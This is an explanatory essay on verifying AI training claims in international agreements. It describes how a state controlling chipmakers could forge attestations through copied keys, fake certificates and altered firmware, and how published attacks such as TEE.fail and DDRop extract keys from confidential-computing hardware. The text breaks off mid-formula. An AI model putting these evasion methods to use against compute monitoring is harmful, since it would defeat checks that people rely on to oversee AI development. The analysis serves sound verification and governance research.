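# Verifying AI training claims when the state making them can tamper with or build its own AI chips

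## The claim, the two states and what the prover controls

Verifying AI training means checking what another party says about how it trained an AI model. Researchers have studied it mainly for use in international agreements. In such an agreement, two rival states promise that their largest training runs will follow some rule. Neither will take the other's word for it, and neither will open its models and data to inspection, because the other would like to steal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, surveys ways to verify compliance under these conditions. The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from computer security. The prover makes a claim and tries to show that it is true, and the verifier checks it. Here the prover is a state, together with the companies it can direct, and the verifier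 is a rival state or an international body.

Suppose state P has trained a model and wants state V to accept three claims. First, the model is the one whose hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) P has published. Second, P trained it on a dataset whose hash it has also published, using a written procedure that specifies the architecture, the code and the order of the data. Third, the training run took fewer than X arithmetic operations, where X is the limit the two states agreed on. V has seen neither the model nor the data.

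The limit on computing looks like the core of the claim, but it comes almost for free once V believes the rest. The number of operations follows from the architecture and the training data, as Baker and colleagues note, so if P really ran the stated procedure on the stated data, V can work out the total. The hard part is knowing whether P did. (Whether a limit of X operations would make anyone safer is another matter, which they leave open.)

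### Two kinds of evidence

P can give V statements signed by the chips that did the work, or a mathematical proof about the computation.

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as an Nvidia GPU or one of Huawei's Ascend processors. A large training run uses thousands of them for months.

A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a file without revealing it. If P changes one bit of the dataset, the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second dataset with the same hash. P can mix in a random number before hashing so that V can't test guesses about the contents. The commitment stops P from swapping the file later, but it is not evidence that anything P says about the file is true.

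An *attestation* is a chip's signed statement about what software it is running. It rests on a *root of trust*, which consists of a secret key and a first piece of boot code, both fixed in the chip at manufacture. The boot code starts only approved software, and the chip uses the key to sign a report of what started. V checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, which normally also approves the software.

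A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected mode of a processor, meant to shield a program from the machine's owner and to attest to which program is running. The industry markets this as Confidential Computing. P could load its secret model and V its secret tests into a TEE, and each would see only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have built or announced TEEs for AI chips, but they expect that capable attackers could hack the present versions.

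A *cryptographic proof of training* is a piece of data showing that the committed weights (the numbers that make up the model) result from the stated procedure on the committed data. P produces the proof, which takes a great deal of computation. V checks it by running a program on its own machine, and this check does not depend on who built P's chips. *Soundness* means that a false statement passes the check only with a stated, tiny probability. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

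The verifier, V, relies on attestations signed by a chip that sits in a building controlled by the prover, P. An attestation's value therefore depends entirely on what P could have done to the chip before it signed anything.

### Three levels of control over the chips

At level 1, P alters accelerators that a foreign company designed and had made abroad. P may have bought them openly or intercepted a shipment meant for someone else. It can open a chip's package, try to read the secret key from the silicon, or attach circuitry that interferes with what the chip reports. The maker is still outside P's reach, and if the maker cooperates, V can ask which keys it issued and what an unaltered chip looks like.

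At level 2, P controls a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips, which produces another party's design. P can now tamper with a chip before it is finished by adding a *hardware trojan*, a hidden malicious change to the design or manufacture. If the foundry also installs the keys, P can keep copies. The designer still has the original drawings, so V can compare a finished chip with a reference that did not come from P, though the comparison may be hard.

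At level 3, P's own companies design the accelerator, make it and certify its key, so V has no independent source for the drawings, the chips or the list of genuine keys. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of evidence from inside the chip, and at level 3 the supplier is also the party under suspicion.

These levels describe the state making the claim. Under a mutual agreement, each state would make claims to the other, so the levels apply to both. If the United States were P and China were V, the certificate on an Nvidia chip would come from an American company, and China would have as little reason to accept it as the United States has to accept one from Huawei.

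For China, level 3 is already the norm for new equipment. The Taipei research firm TrendForce forecast in June 2026 that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market that year. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) divides that share into 56 percent for chip companies led by Huawei and Cambricon and 23 percent for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. Foreign suppliers would keep 21 percent, down from 34 percent in 2025. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) reported that domestic products were on track to take nearly 90 percent of the narrower market for high-end AI chips.

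These forecasts are unstable. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that as late as December 2025 the same firm expected about 50 percent for high-end chips. The article also doubts that Chinese makers can produce enough chips. To hold the market at its 2025 size of about 4 million accelerators, they would have to raise output roughly 2.2 times in a year, and China does not yet have a domestic supply of the high-bandwidth memory that such chips normally use. The share could reach 90 percent partly because the market shrinks.

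The forecasts also count new sales, and data centres keep their old machines. Tom's Hardware cites figures for 2025 in which Nvidia shipped 2.2 million accelerators to China and Huawei shipped 812,000. So a prover in China's position runs both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend machines. A run on the Nvidia machines is a level 1 problem for V, and a run on the Ascend machines is a level 3 problem. Unless the agreement specifies which machines to use for the declared run, P chooses. A slow chip can carry a forged signature as well as a fast one, so it hardly matters here that Chinese chips may be slower. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called China "probably many years behind" in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

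### A prover that cheats only in secret

No verifier can make cheating impossible for an opponent with a state's laboratories and intelligence services, but it may not have to. A state that wanted to defy the agreement openly could leave it, so one that stays in and cheats wants the other side to keep believing that it complies, which gives V some leverage.

Aumann and Lindell formally defined this sort of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two models. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages. A *malicious* party may do anything, and protection against it tends to be inefficient. A *covert* adversary may also do anything, but it does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell expect such behaviour in political and diplomatic settings, among others. Each protocol has a deterrence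 factor ε between 0 and 1, which means that if a party attempts to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε. The guarantee covers only the chance of detection, so the attempt may still succeed.

Their construction shows the effect of this relaxation. One party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check that it was prepared honestly. A party that has doctored one copy is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies ε is 9/10, and the work involved rises moderately. Detection is not close to certain, but it doesn't need to be to deter a party that fears exposure.

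For P and V the reasoning comes down to one inequality. Let G be what P gains by cheating, L what it loses if V catches it, and p the probability that V does. P holds back if

p × L > G.

This assumes that P keeps the gain even when caught, which is the cautious assumption for V. If P would lose five times as much from exposure as it stands to gain, V needs a p above one in five. When the cheating is spread out, V can reach that by checking a small random share of segments. If P has falsified 200 segments of a training record and V examines each segment with a probability of one in a hundred, the chance that V examines at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. This chance counts towards p only if V can recognise a false segment, which depends on the three levels. If P made the chip and kept the key, a false attestation can look exactly like a true one, and then more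 sampling does not raise p.

The other two terms, G and L, are also a problem. Aumann and Lindell say that a covert party weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating. If P's leaders believe that a lead in AI would decide the contest between the two states, G may be larger than any penalty V can credibly threaten. L depends on whether V can show that what it found was deceit. A mismatched hash may come from a broken disk, and if P can blame the disk every time, L is small whatever the value of p. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and then to a demand that P pause the machines concerned.

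P can also estimate p better than the verifier can, because it can rehearse an attack at home on as many copies of its own accelerator as it wants. Deterrence depends on P's own estimate of p, and P will attempt the real attack only after the rehearsals have gone well.

### Declared and undeclared computing

All of this concerns the run that P has described. V also worries that P trained something else and didn't disclose it. Baker and colleagues build their framework on this distinction, asking first whether the *declared* uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and then whether there are *undeclared* uses. They use "large-scale" to mean roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

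Each question covers two cases. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something that breaks the rules, such as a run of more than X operations that P hopes nobody will add up. Undeclared computing can take place in a data centre that V knows about, on machines that P reports as idle or busy with other work, or in a data centre that V does not know about.

In the example, attestations and cryptographic proofs both help show whether the declaration is true. Even a perfect proof that P trained the published model within the limit would not rule out a second, larger model in an unlisted building. That would not matter if V only wanted to know where the published model came from, and Baker and colleagues accept that such narrower claims can be verified with less checking. But verifying an agreement to keep *all* training under X requires knowing both whether the declaration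 is true and whether it leaves any training out.

It also needs them to be about equally good. A prover that means to cheat will do it where V is least likely to notice, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part. (This rule of thumb ignores the possibility that P spreads small violations over several places.) If V would catch a false declaration 95 times in 100 and a hidden data centre 10 times in 100, P builds the data centre, and V's chance of catching P is 10 percent. Better proofs would not raise that figure. V would need evidence from outside the declared run, such as power readings, intelligence, people who talk, or a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic between machines so that someone can record or hash it.

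### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have announced no agreement that requires this kind of verification. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Anything beyond superficial verification would require some openness, even if cryptography limited what was revealed.

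The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet working. Bessent had said the two sides would use the coming talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting contains a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Proof of how a state trained a model would not help anyone check that promise, because it concerns how AI is used.

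American export controls on chips have become less prominent in US-China AI talks. Former US officials have said that in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to an end to the controls. The American trade representative said the controls did not come up in the AI talks just before the September 2026 summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, attributes the change to China's growing confidence in making its own chips. If he is right, China's progress in chipmaking has removed an obstacle from the talks, but it also moves China further into level 3, where a chip's signature gives the other side the least assurance.

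## How a chip attests to a training run, and how its maker can forge the evidence

A state that controls a chip's maker can tamper with the evidence behind an attestation at every stage, starting in the factory, before the chip signs anything.

The best-documented example of attestation in an AI accelerator is Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with its Hopper GPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how it works on the H100. Nvidia publishes only an outline, so they modified the open parts of its driver to log messages, extracted real attestation reports and compared their findings with Nvidia's patents. Some details remain inferences because much of the software runs inside the GPU, where nobody outside Nvidia can observe it.

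Nvidia built this system for cloud customers who don't trust the company running the machines, and both sides can treat Nvidia as neutral. An agreement between the United States and China has no neutral chipmaker, so at each step the verifier, V, has to ask what the prover, P, could do if the chipmaker were one of P's own companies. This is level 3, and China is in this position with Huawei's Ascend chips.

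### The device key

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses, which are tiny links that the factory sets once. Gu and colleagues describe the key as unique to each chip, unchangeable, and readable only by one small security processor inside the GPU.

*ZTEE*, an essay by the blockchain group Flashbots on securing the chip supply chain, compares ways to give a chip such a key. With *key injection*, someone generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in. The essay cites a secret in Intel's SGX processors as an example. The chip can also generate its own key, either from electrical noise in its circuits or from small manufacturing differences that no factory can reproduce on purpose. For this approach, the essay cites Apple's Secure Enclave.

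If P's company injects the keys, it can keep copies. A private key is a few dozen bytes, so the keys to 100,000 accelerators would fit in a few megabytes. Generating the key on the chip makes copying harder, but someone may still be able to extract it before the chip's protections are active. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties with access to a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps. A level 3 state also designs the noise circuit, so it could make one whose output it can predict.

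V cannot rely on finding such a copy by examining the chip, because copying a key at the factory changes nothing in it. A hardware trojan, by contrast, is a physical change that V can at least look for.

### The certificate

V needs reason to believe that a public key belongs to a real accelerator. Nvidia provides this through a chain of five certificates. The chain starts with a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself, followed by certificates for the chip model, the unit that provisions keys, the individual device, and the key that signs attestation reports. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the others.

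The verifying software replaces the root certificate it receives with its own local copy, so a tampered driver can't substitute a different one. It then checks every signature in the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to determine whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

These precautions work against a dishonest data centre but not against whoever holds the root key. P could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and have its chip company certify that the key belongs to an accelerator that does not exist. V's local copy of the root certificate would not expose the forgery, because the root is genuine. If V checked whether the certificate had been revoked, P's company would supply the answer.

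Flashbots lists phony certificates and copied keys as the most obvious weaknesses in the arrangement. Phony certificates add nonexistent machines to the count, so V might notice if it received reports from 12,000 accelerators in a building with room for 10,000. Counting wouldn't reveal a copied key, because the key belongs to a chip that does exist.

### The firmware

When the H100 starts, it checks each piece of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) before letting it run. Read-only code in the GPU checks the firmware of a first security processor, and on some boards a separate controller from the American company Microchip checks it too. The security processor then checks the first piece of code for the GPU's system processor, and that code checks the larger program it loads next. Each piece must carry a valid signature from Nvidia, so the GPU won't accept firmware that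 a data centre has written itself.

A level 3 state can get altered firmware signed. That firmware might let the host computer change data in the accelerator's memory during training, or report the expected hash for the next program it loads, whatever that program is.

Altered firmware has a different hash, which unaltered boot code would report. To get around this, P can alter the boot code, which its company also designed, or publish the new hash as the correct one.

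### The signed report

The H100's report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also gives the driver and firmware versions, so that V knows which reference hashes to look up.

To stop P from replaying an old report, V first sends a fresh random number. The signature covers that number together with the measurements:

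σ = Sign(sk, n ‖ m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ … ‖ m₆₄ ‖ d)

Here n is V's random number, the m's are the measurements, d is the version information, sk is the private signing key, and ‖ joins the items into one message. V accepts the report if σ is valid under the matching public key, the certificates connect that key to the root, and each measurement matches a permitted reference value.

V can conclude from this that someone who had sk signed these values after V sent n. To conclude that a genuine accelerator is running the approved software, V also has to assume that sk exists only in a genuine chip and that this chip correctly hashes whatever it loads. If P has a copy of sk, a program on a laptop can read n, add the expected hashes and sign them together.

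Nvidia adds a safeguard. The signing key is not the Device Identity Key itself. The GPU derives it by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. In simplified form:

sk = KDF(s, h(f))

where s is the fused secret, h(f) is the hash of the firmware, and KDF is a function that turns the two into a key. If someone gets altered firmware to run, the chip derives a different key, and the old certificate no longer fits. This makes life harder for a thief who doesn't know s. In a design of this kind, a maker that kept s could compute the signing key for the approved firmware on any computer, without running the firmware at all.

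The reference hashes are a weakness too. Nvidia's verifying software downloads them in signed files from an Nvidia service. In P's version of the system, P's company would run that service and could list the hash of altered firmware as normal.

Even a correct reference hash only identifies a file, so V still doesn't know what the file does. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes standards for this technology, accepts that opaque hashes mean little if a state compels a cloud company to deploy compromised software. It proposes tying each hash to an audit or to published software that anyone can inspect. V could go further by asking for the source code, compiling it and comparing the resulting hash with the reference hash. This would expose false reference hashes, but P could still sign the correct hash with a copied key.

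### From firmware to a training run

The evidence described so far concerns the accelerator's firmware and settings. Verifying P's claim also requires connecting that evidence to the data, procedure and weights in the claim.

On Nvidia systems, the connection goes through the server's main processor, which runs the training program inside a protected virtual machine and produces its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. V receives a signed measurement of the virtual machine from an Intel processor and a report from the Nvidia GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys for the session only after the attestation chain passes verification. V therefore relies on two American chipmakers.

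To support P's claim, the measured training program would also have to keep a log. It could hash each batch of data as it arrives, count the operations, hash the weights at intervals and sign the log with a key created inside the protected environment. The processor's attestation could include the matching public key. This would tie the log to a particular program on a particular machine, but V could trust the log only as far as it trusted the attestation.

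These protections have gaps even if the chip's makers are honest. Gu and colleagues found that the host computer of an Nvidia H100 could see and change some of the control data that accompanies encrypted commands to the GPU. This might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands, though it could not read or rewrite their contents. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommend encrypting the control data as well.

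Scale is another difficulty. Their tests used one GPU at a time because confidential computing on their machine did not support more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limitation for large training runs. On Blackwell, Nvidia now encrypts the links between GPUs in a multi-GPU system, which partly removes this limitation. But a large training run spans many such systems, and V would need evidence about all of them and how they were connected.

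A valid report also doesn't show where the accelerator is, so P could declare one building and send reports from accelerators in another. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation doesn't establish location and that it depends on the vendor's keys.

### Why checking more signatures doesn't help

Suppose P declares that 10,000 of its own accelerators spent 90 days training the published model on the published data, but it actually used different data. P's chip company kept the secrets of all 10,000 chips, and a single server holds them. Whenever V sends a random number, the server derives the right key, fills in the hashes V expects, and signs the response.

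V might demand a report from every chip every hour, or 21.6 million reports over the 90 days, and all of them would pass even if P forged them. A signature scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message. P has the key, so it can sign forged reports without breaking the scheme. The forged reports have the same format as honest ones, carry valid signatures and lead back to the same root certificate. V couldn't detect them by using longer keys or checking every signature twice.

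Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Let E be the set of reports V has received:

odds of honesty after E = odds before E × Pr(E if P is honest) / Pr(E if P is cheating)

If a cheating P can produce exactly the reports that an honest P would have produced, the fraction is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so V should believe what it believed before the first report, however many reports arrive.

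Even in this worst case, P could still make a mistake. The log must end with the hash of the weights P published, the operation count must fit the stated architecture, and the timing must fit anything V can observe from outside, such as how much power the building drew. V can make P commit to its account early by demanding reports during the run. But to catch a contradiction, V needs something to compare those reports with other than more reports signed with P's keys.

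A secret store of keys is also a risk for P. An employee could take some of the keys abroad and show V that P was able to forge reports, which V could not learn by checking signatures. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of this well. It depends on how many people know about the store, and P could keep that number small.

Ansari thinks attacks by the maker are the more serious danger from states. Opening and probing thousands of chips one at a time is too slow and expensive to be worthwhile, but a backdoor added during design, fabrication or packaging reaches an entire production run. Since perfect protection is unrealistic, Ansari proposes that verification hardware should be *tamper-evident*, so that a state that attacks its own chips leaves signs for inspectors to find. This is a reasonable aim for altered circuits, but it doesn't cover a key copied at the factory, which is probably the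 cheapest attack available at level 3.

### Huawei's research designs

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich Research Center have designed attestation for the company's Ascend accelerators, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presented the original design, and *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) extended it to training.

These designs trust only the NPU and treat the whole host computer as hostile, so they don't need a protected environment on the server's main processor. The vendor fuses a secret key into the chip at manufacture, and the chip accepts only firmware the vendor has signed. The model owner and the data owner each set up a shared secret with the NPU and send their material encrypted. When the host orders the NPU to start, the NPU first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks the list of tasks,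 decrypts the model and data, runs the computation and encrypts the result before the host can read it.

The check on the tasks is useful to V because it is closer to the content of a training claim than a firmware hash is. The NPU confirms that it is about to run the agreed operations, such as a matrix multiplication, in the agreed order. For training, GuardAIn covers calculating the error, calculating how each weight should change, and updating the weights.

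The task check uses message authentication codes, which rely on a secret that both sides share, so anyone who can check a code can also produce one. An inspector who receives the codes afterwards therefore learns nothing from them. To use the check, V would have to take part in the session and hold one of the secrets, perhaps in the role the designers give to the data owner.

Both prototypes ran on one chip model, the Ascend 910A, with modified firmware. The Ascend-CC tests covered only inference (running a finished model). The protection slowed a small 125-million-parameter language model by 16 percent on 50-token inputs, but by only 0.91 percent on inputs of about 2,000 tokens. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally slowed by less than 0.1 percent. Loading the small model took 50 to 71 percent longer, a one-time delay of about 0.17 seconds.

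GuardAIn added measurements for training, which showed an overhead of 0.16 percent for a language model with 162 million parameters and about 0.0003 percent for ResNet-152, an image classifier. Both jobs are tiny compared with the runs an international agreement would cover. The researchers did not train anything like Llama 2, because even its version with 7 billion parameters takes about 184,000 GPU hours.

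The overhead would probably differ on a large cluster. GuardAIn protects work on a single NPU, and its designers list scaling to multiple NPUs as a limitation. NPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, which they would have to encrypt. The link between Ascend 910A chips carries 60 gigabytes per second, but the prototype's encryption software reached 6.1 gigabytes per second at best and about 1.6 on larger pieces of data. Dhar and colleagues conclude that dedicated encryption hardware would be necessary.

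Neither paper tests the root of trust, which is the part V would worry about most. Both describe the fused key and a security module as parts of the chip, but the researchers built their additions in the firmware, driver and other software. They assume that a system for distributing and certifying keys already exists. In their tests, a simple server program stood in for the model's owner, using a secret it had already agreed with the NPU, so the measurements begin after the point where an outsider would have to establish that the NPU was genuine. The measurements are decent evidence that encryption and memory locking add little overhead on one chip.

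With Nvidia, by contrast, Gu and colleagues extracted real certificates and reports from commercial H100s. Nvidia's root of trust exists and works.

In its security analysis, GuardAIn argues that an attacker can't pass off a simulated NPU as a real one because the attacker lacks the private key. This holds for a dishonest cloud company, but it wouldn't hold for Huawei if Huawei kept copies of the key. GuardAIn was never meant to protect customers from the chip's maker.

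It is also unclear whether Huawei's Ascend accelerators on sale today can attest to a foreign verifier. Huawei's documentation for the Kunpeng 950, a general-purpose server processor, lists remote attestation and a way to bring attached devices into the protected environment, and gives protecting AI models as one use. But the documentation's introduction doesn't mention Ascend or identify who certifies the keys.

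### Who controls the root of trust

If P's accelerators have no root of trust, V gets no hardware evidence. P can hand over logs, but these are only more detailed claims by P. V will know that it has to look for evidence elsewhere.

A root of trust controlled only by P's own vendor can mislead V, because its reports look just like the ones Nvidia's customers rely on. The reports give V almost no extra assurance if the state can direct the vendor. A Chinese ministry could still use Huawei's attestations to check a Chinese AI company, and V would benefit indirectly if P's government were sincere but one of its companies were not. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about cloud computing, where collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies. It adds that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. A state at level 3 has likewise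 combined the two roles, on a national scale.

V would be much better off if it could decide for itself which keys to accept. One way is to *enrol* the existing keys by sending inspectors to the data centre to connect to each accelerator and add its public key to V's own list. P could then no longer invent chips by issuing certificates. But enrolment doesn't replace the private keys, so any copies P made at the factory would still work.

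*Re-keying* would make those copies useless. The chip would generate a new key pair in the inspectors' presence, and V would certify the public half. Flashbots suggests something close to this, in which the chip generates its key only when someone verifies it or the operator receives it, so there is less need to trust the parties who handled it earlier. Nvidia's H100 and the Huawei designs fit this plan poorly because their root is a secret that the maker fixes during manufacture. V might enrol such a chip, but it couldn't replace the fused secret.

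Even after re-keying, V has to trust a chip that P designed. Flashbots points out that a verifier can sample the random number generator to see whether its output looks random. This would expose a faulty generator, but P could rig one to compute its numbers from a hidden seed with a good cipher. Those numbers would pass every statistical test, and P could calculate the same key itself. The chip might also leak the new key later or misreport the software it loads. To rule these out, V would have to inspect the silicon, or the two states would have to design the security hardware together.

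### China's suspicion of Nvidia

China raised its own doubts about foreign chips in 2025, in a dispute over the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. In late July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" capabilities, according to McCarthy and Mattingly's August CNN report, *Nvidia and AMD will give US 15% of China sales*. The White House had recommended in July that export controls verify the location of advanced AI chips. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster claimed that the H20 could contain backdoors and reminded Chinese buyers that they could choose not to buy it.

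Nvidia repeatedly denied this. In a blog post, it said its chips had no backdoors, spyware or kill switches, and argued that building them in "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors."

The CNN report contains no technical evidence of a backdoor. Beijing had reasons to discourage purchases whatever it believed about the H20, because it was in trade talks with Washington and was already pressing Chinese companies to rely less on American chips. But the American government had just allowed Nvidia to sell the chip again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and a Chinese official might reasonably doubt that the company could refuse a secret request from Washington. McCarthy and Mattingly compare the Chinese concerns to US concerns about Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

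Nvidia's denial could be true and still not reassure China as a verifier. China complained about hidden functions in the chip, but Nvidia could forge an attestation without them. Nvidia holds the root key of its certificate chain, so it can certify a key that has never been in a chip. It would still have that ability if Chinese engineers took apart a thousand H20s and found nothing wrong with them.

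## Taking keys from chips that another country made

At level 1, the prover, P, gets no help from the chip's maker. Suppose P runs a data centre with Nvidia accelerators and Intel or AMD processors. P owns the building and the machines, so it can work on them for as long as it likes. In October 2025, a group of academics showed that someone in that position can take a key cheaply.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, summarise their TEE.fail attack in *Poster*. The attack requires physical access to the server. It defeated Intel's SGX, which shields a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each shield a whole virtual machine. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and the status "UpToDate" in Intel's own checks. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted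 signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, which is a smaller result because those keys aren't used to prove that the chip is genuine.

The equipment cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000.

The attack also undermines Nvidia's attestation, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor to attest to the program. Using a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI work with no protection. They didn't need a key from the GPU because they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Their examples were a hosted programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model. Both are far smaller than a training run, but a verifier would have the same difficulty detecting a forged report about training.

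### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel says the research does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. After two similar attacks on older machines, Intel had said it would not issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws) and that anyone relying on a platform should understand how well it is physically protected. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

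For a cloud product this is a reasonable position. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, says a customer has to trust the hardware's host, among others, not to attack it physically. It argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. But V is checking the host, so it can't assume the host won't tamper with the hardware.

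A repair will probably require new chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. An older Intel design for personal computers had stronger protection but covered at most 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up part of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

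NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises protection for a whole rack of the company's newest machines. TEE.fail was an attack on Intel and AMD processors, so it is not evidence for or against the security of racks built around a different processor.

### Attacks published in 2026

Physical attacks have become cheaper since TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that an attacker can install in one brief visit. On Intel's TDX, the attack makes a machine sign a false measurement with its own key, so that an altered program passes for an approved one. The attack worked even with a stronger memory setting that Intel had recommended as a defense against an earlier attack. The paper lists access compelled by law enforcement as one way an attacker might reach the machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential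 computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited, that no simple software patch is feasible, and that both companies again place the attack outside their threat models.

Other attacks need no physical access. A team at ETH Zurich forged AMD attestation reports using only software that a cloud host controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates, so V can refuse reports from machines that lack them.

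Updates help less against an attack that Shen and Qin, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in May in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). They used software alone to extract the root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. As on Nvidia's H100, each signing key depends on both the root secret and the firmware version, but anyone with the secret can compute the keys for every version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. V's simplest response would be to reject all Milan chips.

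### Why a state is a harder case than a cloud company

In a commercial cloud, the likely physical attacker is a rogue employee, who has to get past locks, cameras and colleagues. The company itself would lose customers if it were caught stealing from them.

When P is the host, the technicians work under orders and the cameras belong to P. It can also rehearse the theft on spare machines first. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty. She adds that such a state may have had the machines before monitoring began, and may have influence over hardware vendors. (The last of these doesn't apply at level 1.)

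Some blockchain networks already use TEEs in roughly this way, to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. One of them, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars in value each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract the network's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without detection.

P also has to extract a key only once. It can then use the key on any computer to sign any number of false statements for as long as V accepts the key, and V can't easily undo everything P gains this way.

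### How many keys P needs

*Security Highlight* (2025), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, calls this kind of attack "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each Intel platform has its own key, but a verifier can't tell whether a stolen key produced a report, so one theft casts doubt on reports from every platform. Sakurai is more hopeful, because the maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the identity of the chip it came from. Which view is right for V depends on whether V keeps a list of chip identities.

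Suppose P declares 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers of eight, and each server has one attestation key. If V accepts any report with a valid Intel certificate, P can sign reports for all 1,250 servers with one stolen key. If V has instead recorded 1,250 identities and expects a separate report under each, P needs 1,250 keys. P can't invent identities at level 1 because it doesn't control the company that certifies them.

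P needs 1,250 keys rather than 10,000 because it doesn't have to extract the accelerators' keys. Their firmware is unaltered and their reports are true. P lies about the training program, and the server's processor signs that claim. P would need all 10,000 accelerator keys only if each accelerator signed a record of its own work. V must also check that no accelerator identity appears in two servers, or P could reuse one genuine Nvidia report many times.

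Stealing 1,250 keys is a large job, but a state could do it. If a team needs a day per server (a guess, and a practised team may be faster), ten teams would finish in 125 days with about $10,000 of equipment. If P used DDRop instead, the parts for one device per server would cost about $199,000. Both sums are tiny compared with the price of the cluster. P would probably find it harder to keep the theft secret than to pay for it, since dozens of technicians would know.

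P may not have to falsify the whole cluster, however. Gloria Z estimates that 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she wrote the essay as a fellow. The number of servers whose reports P must forge is

k = H / (8 × r × T)

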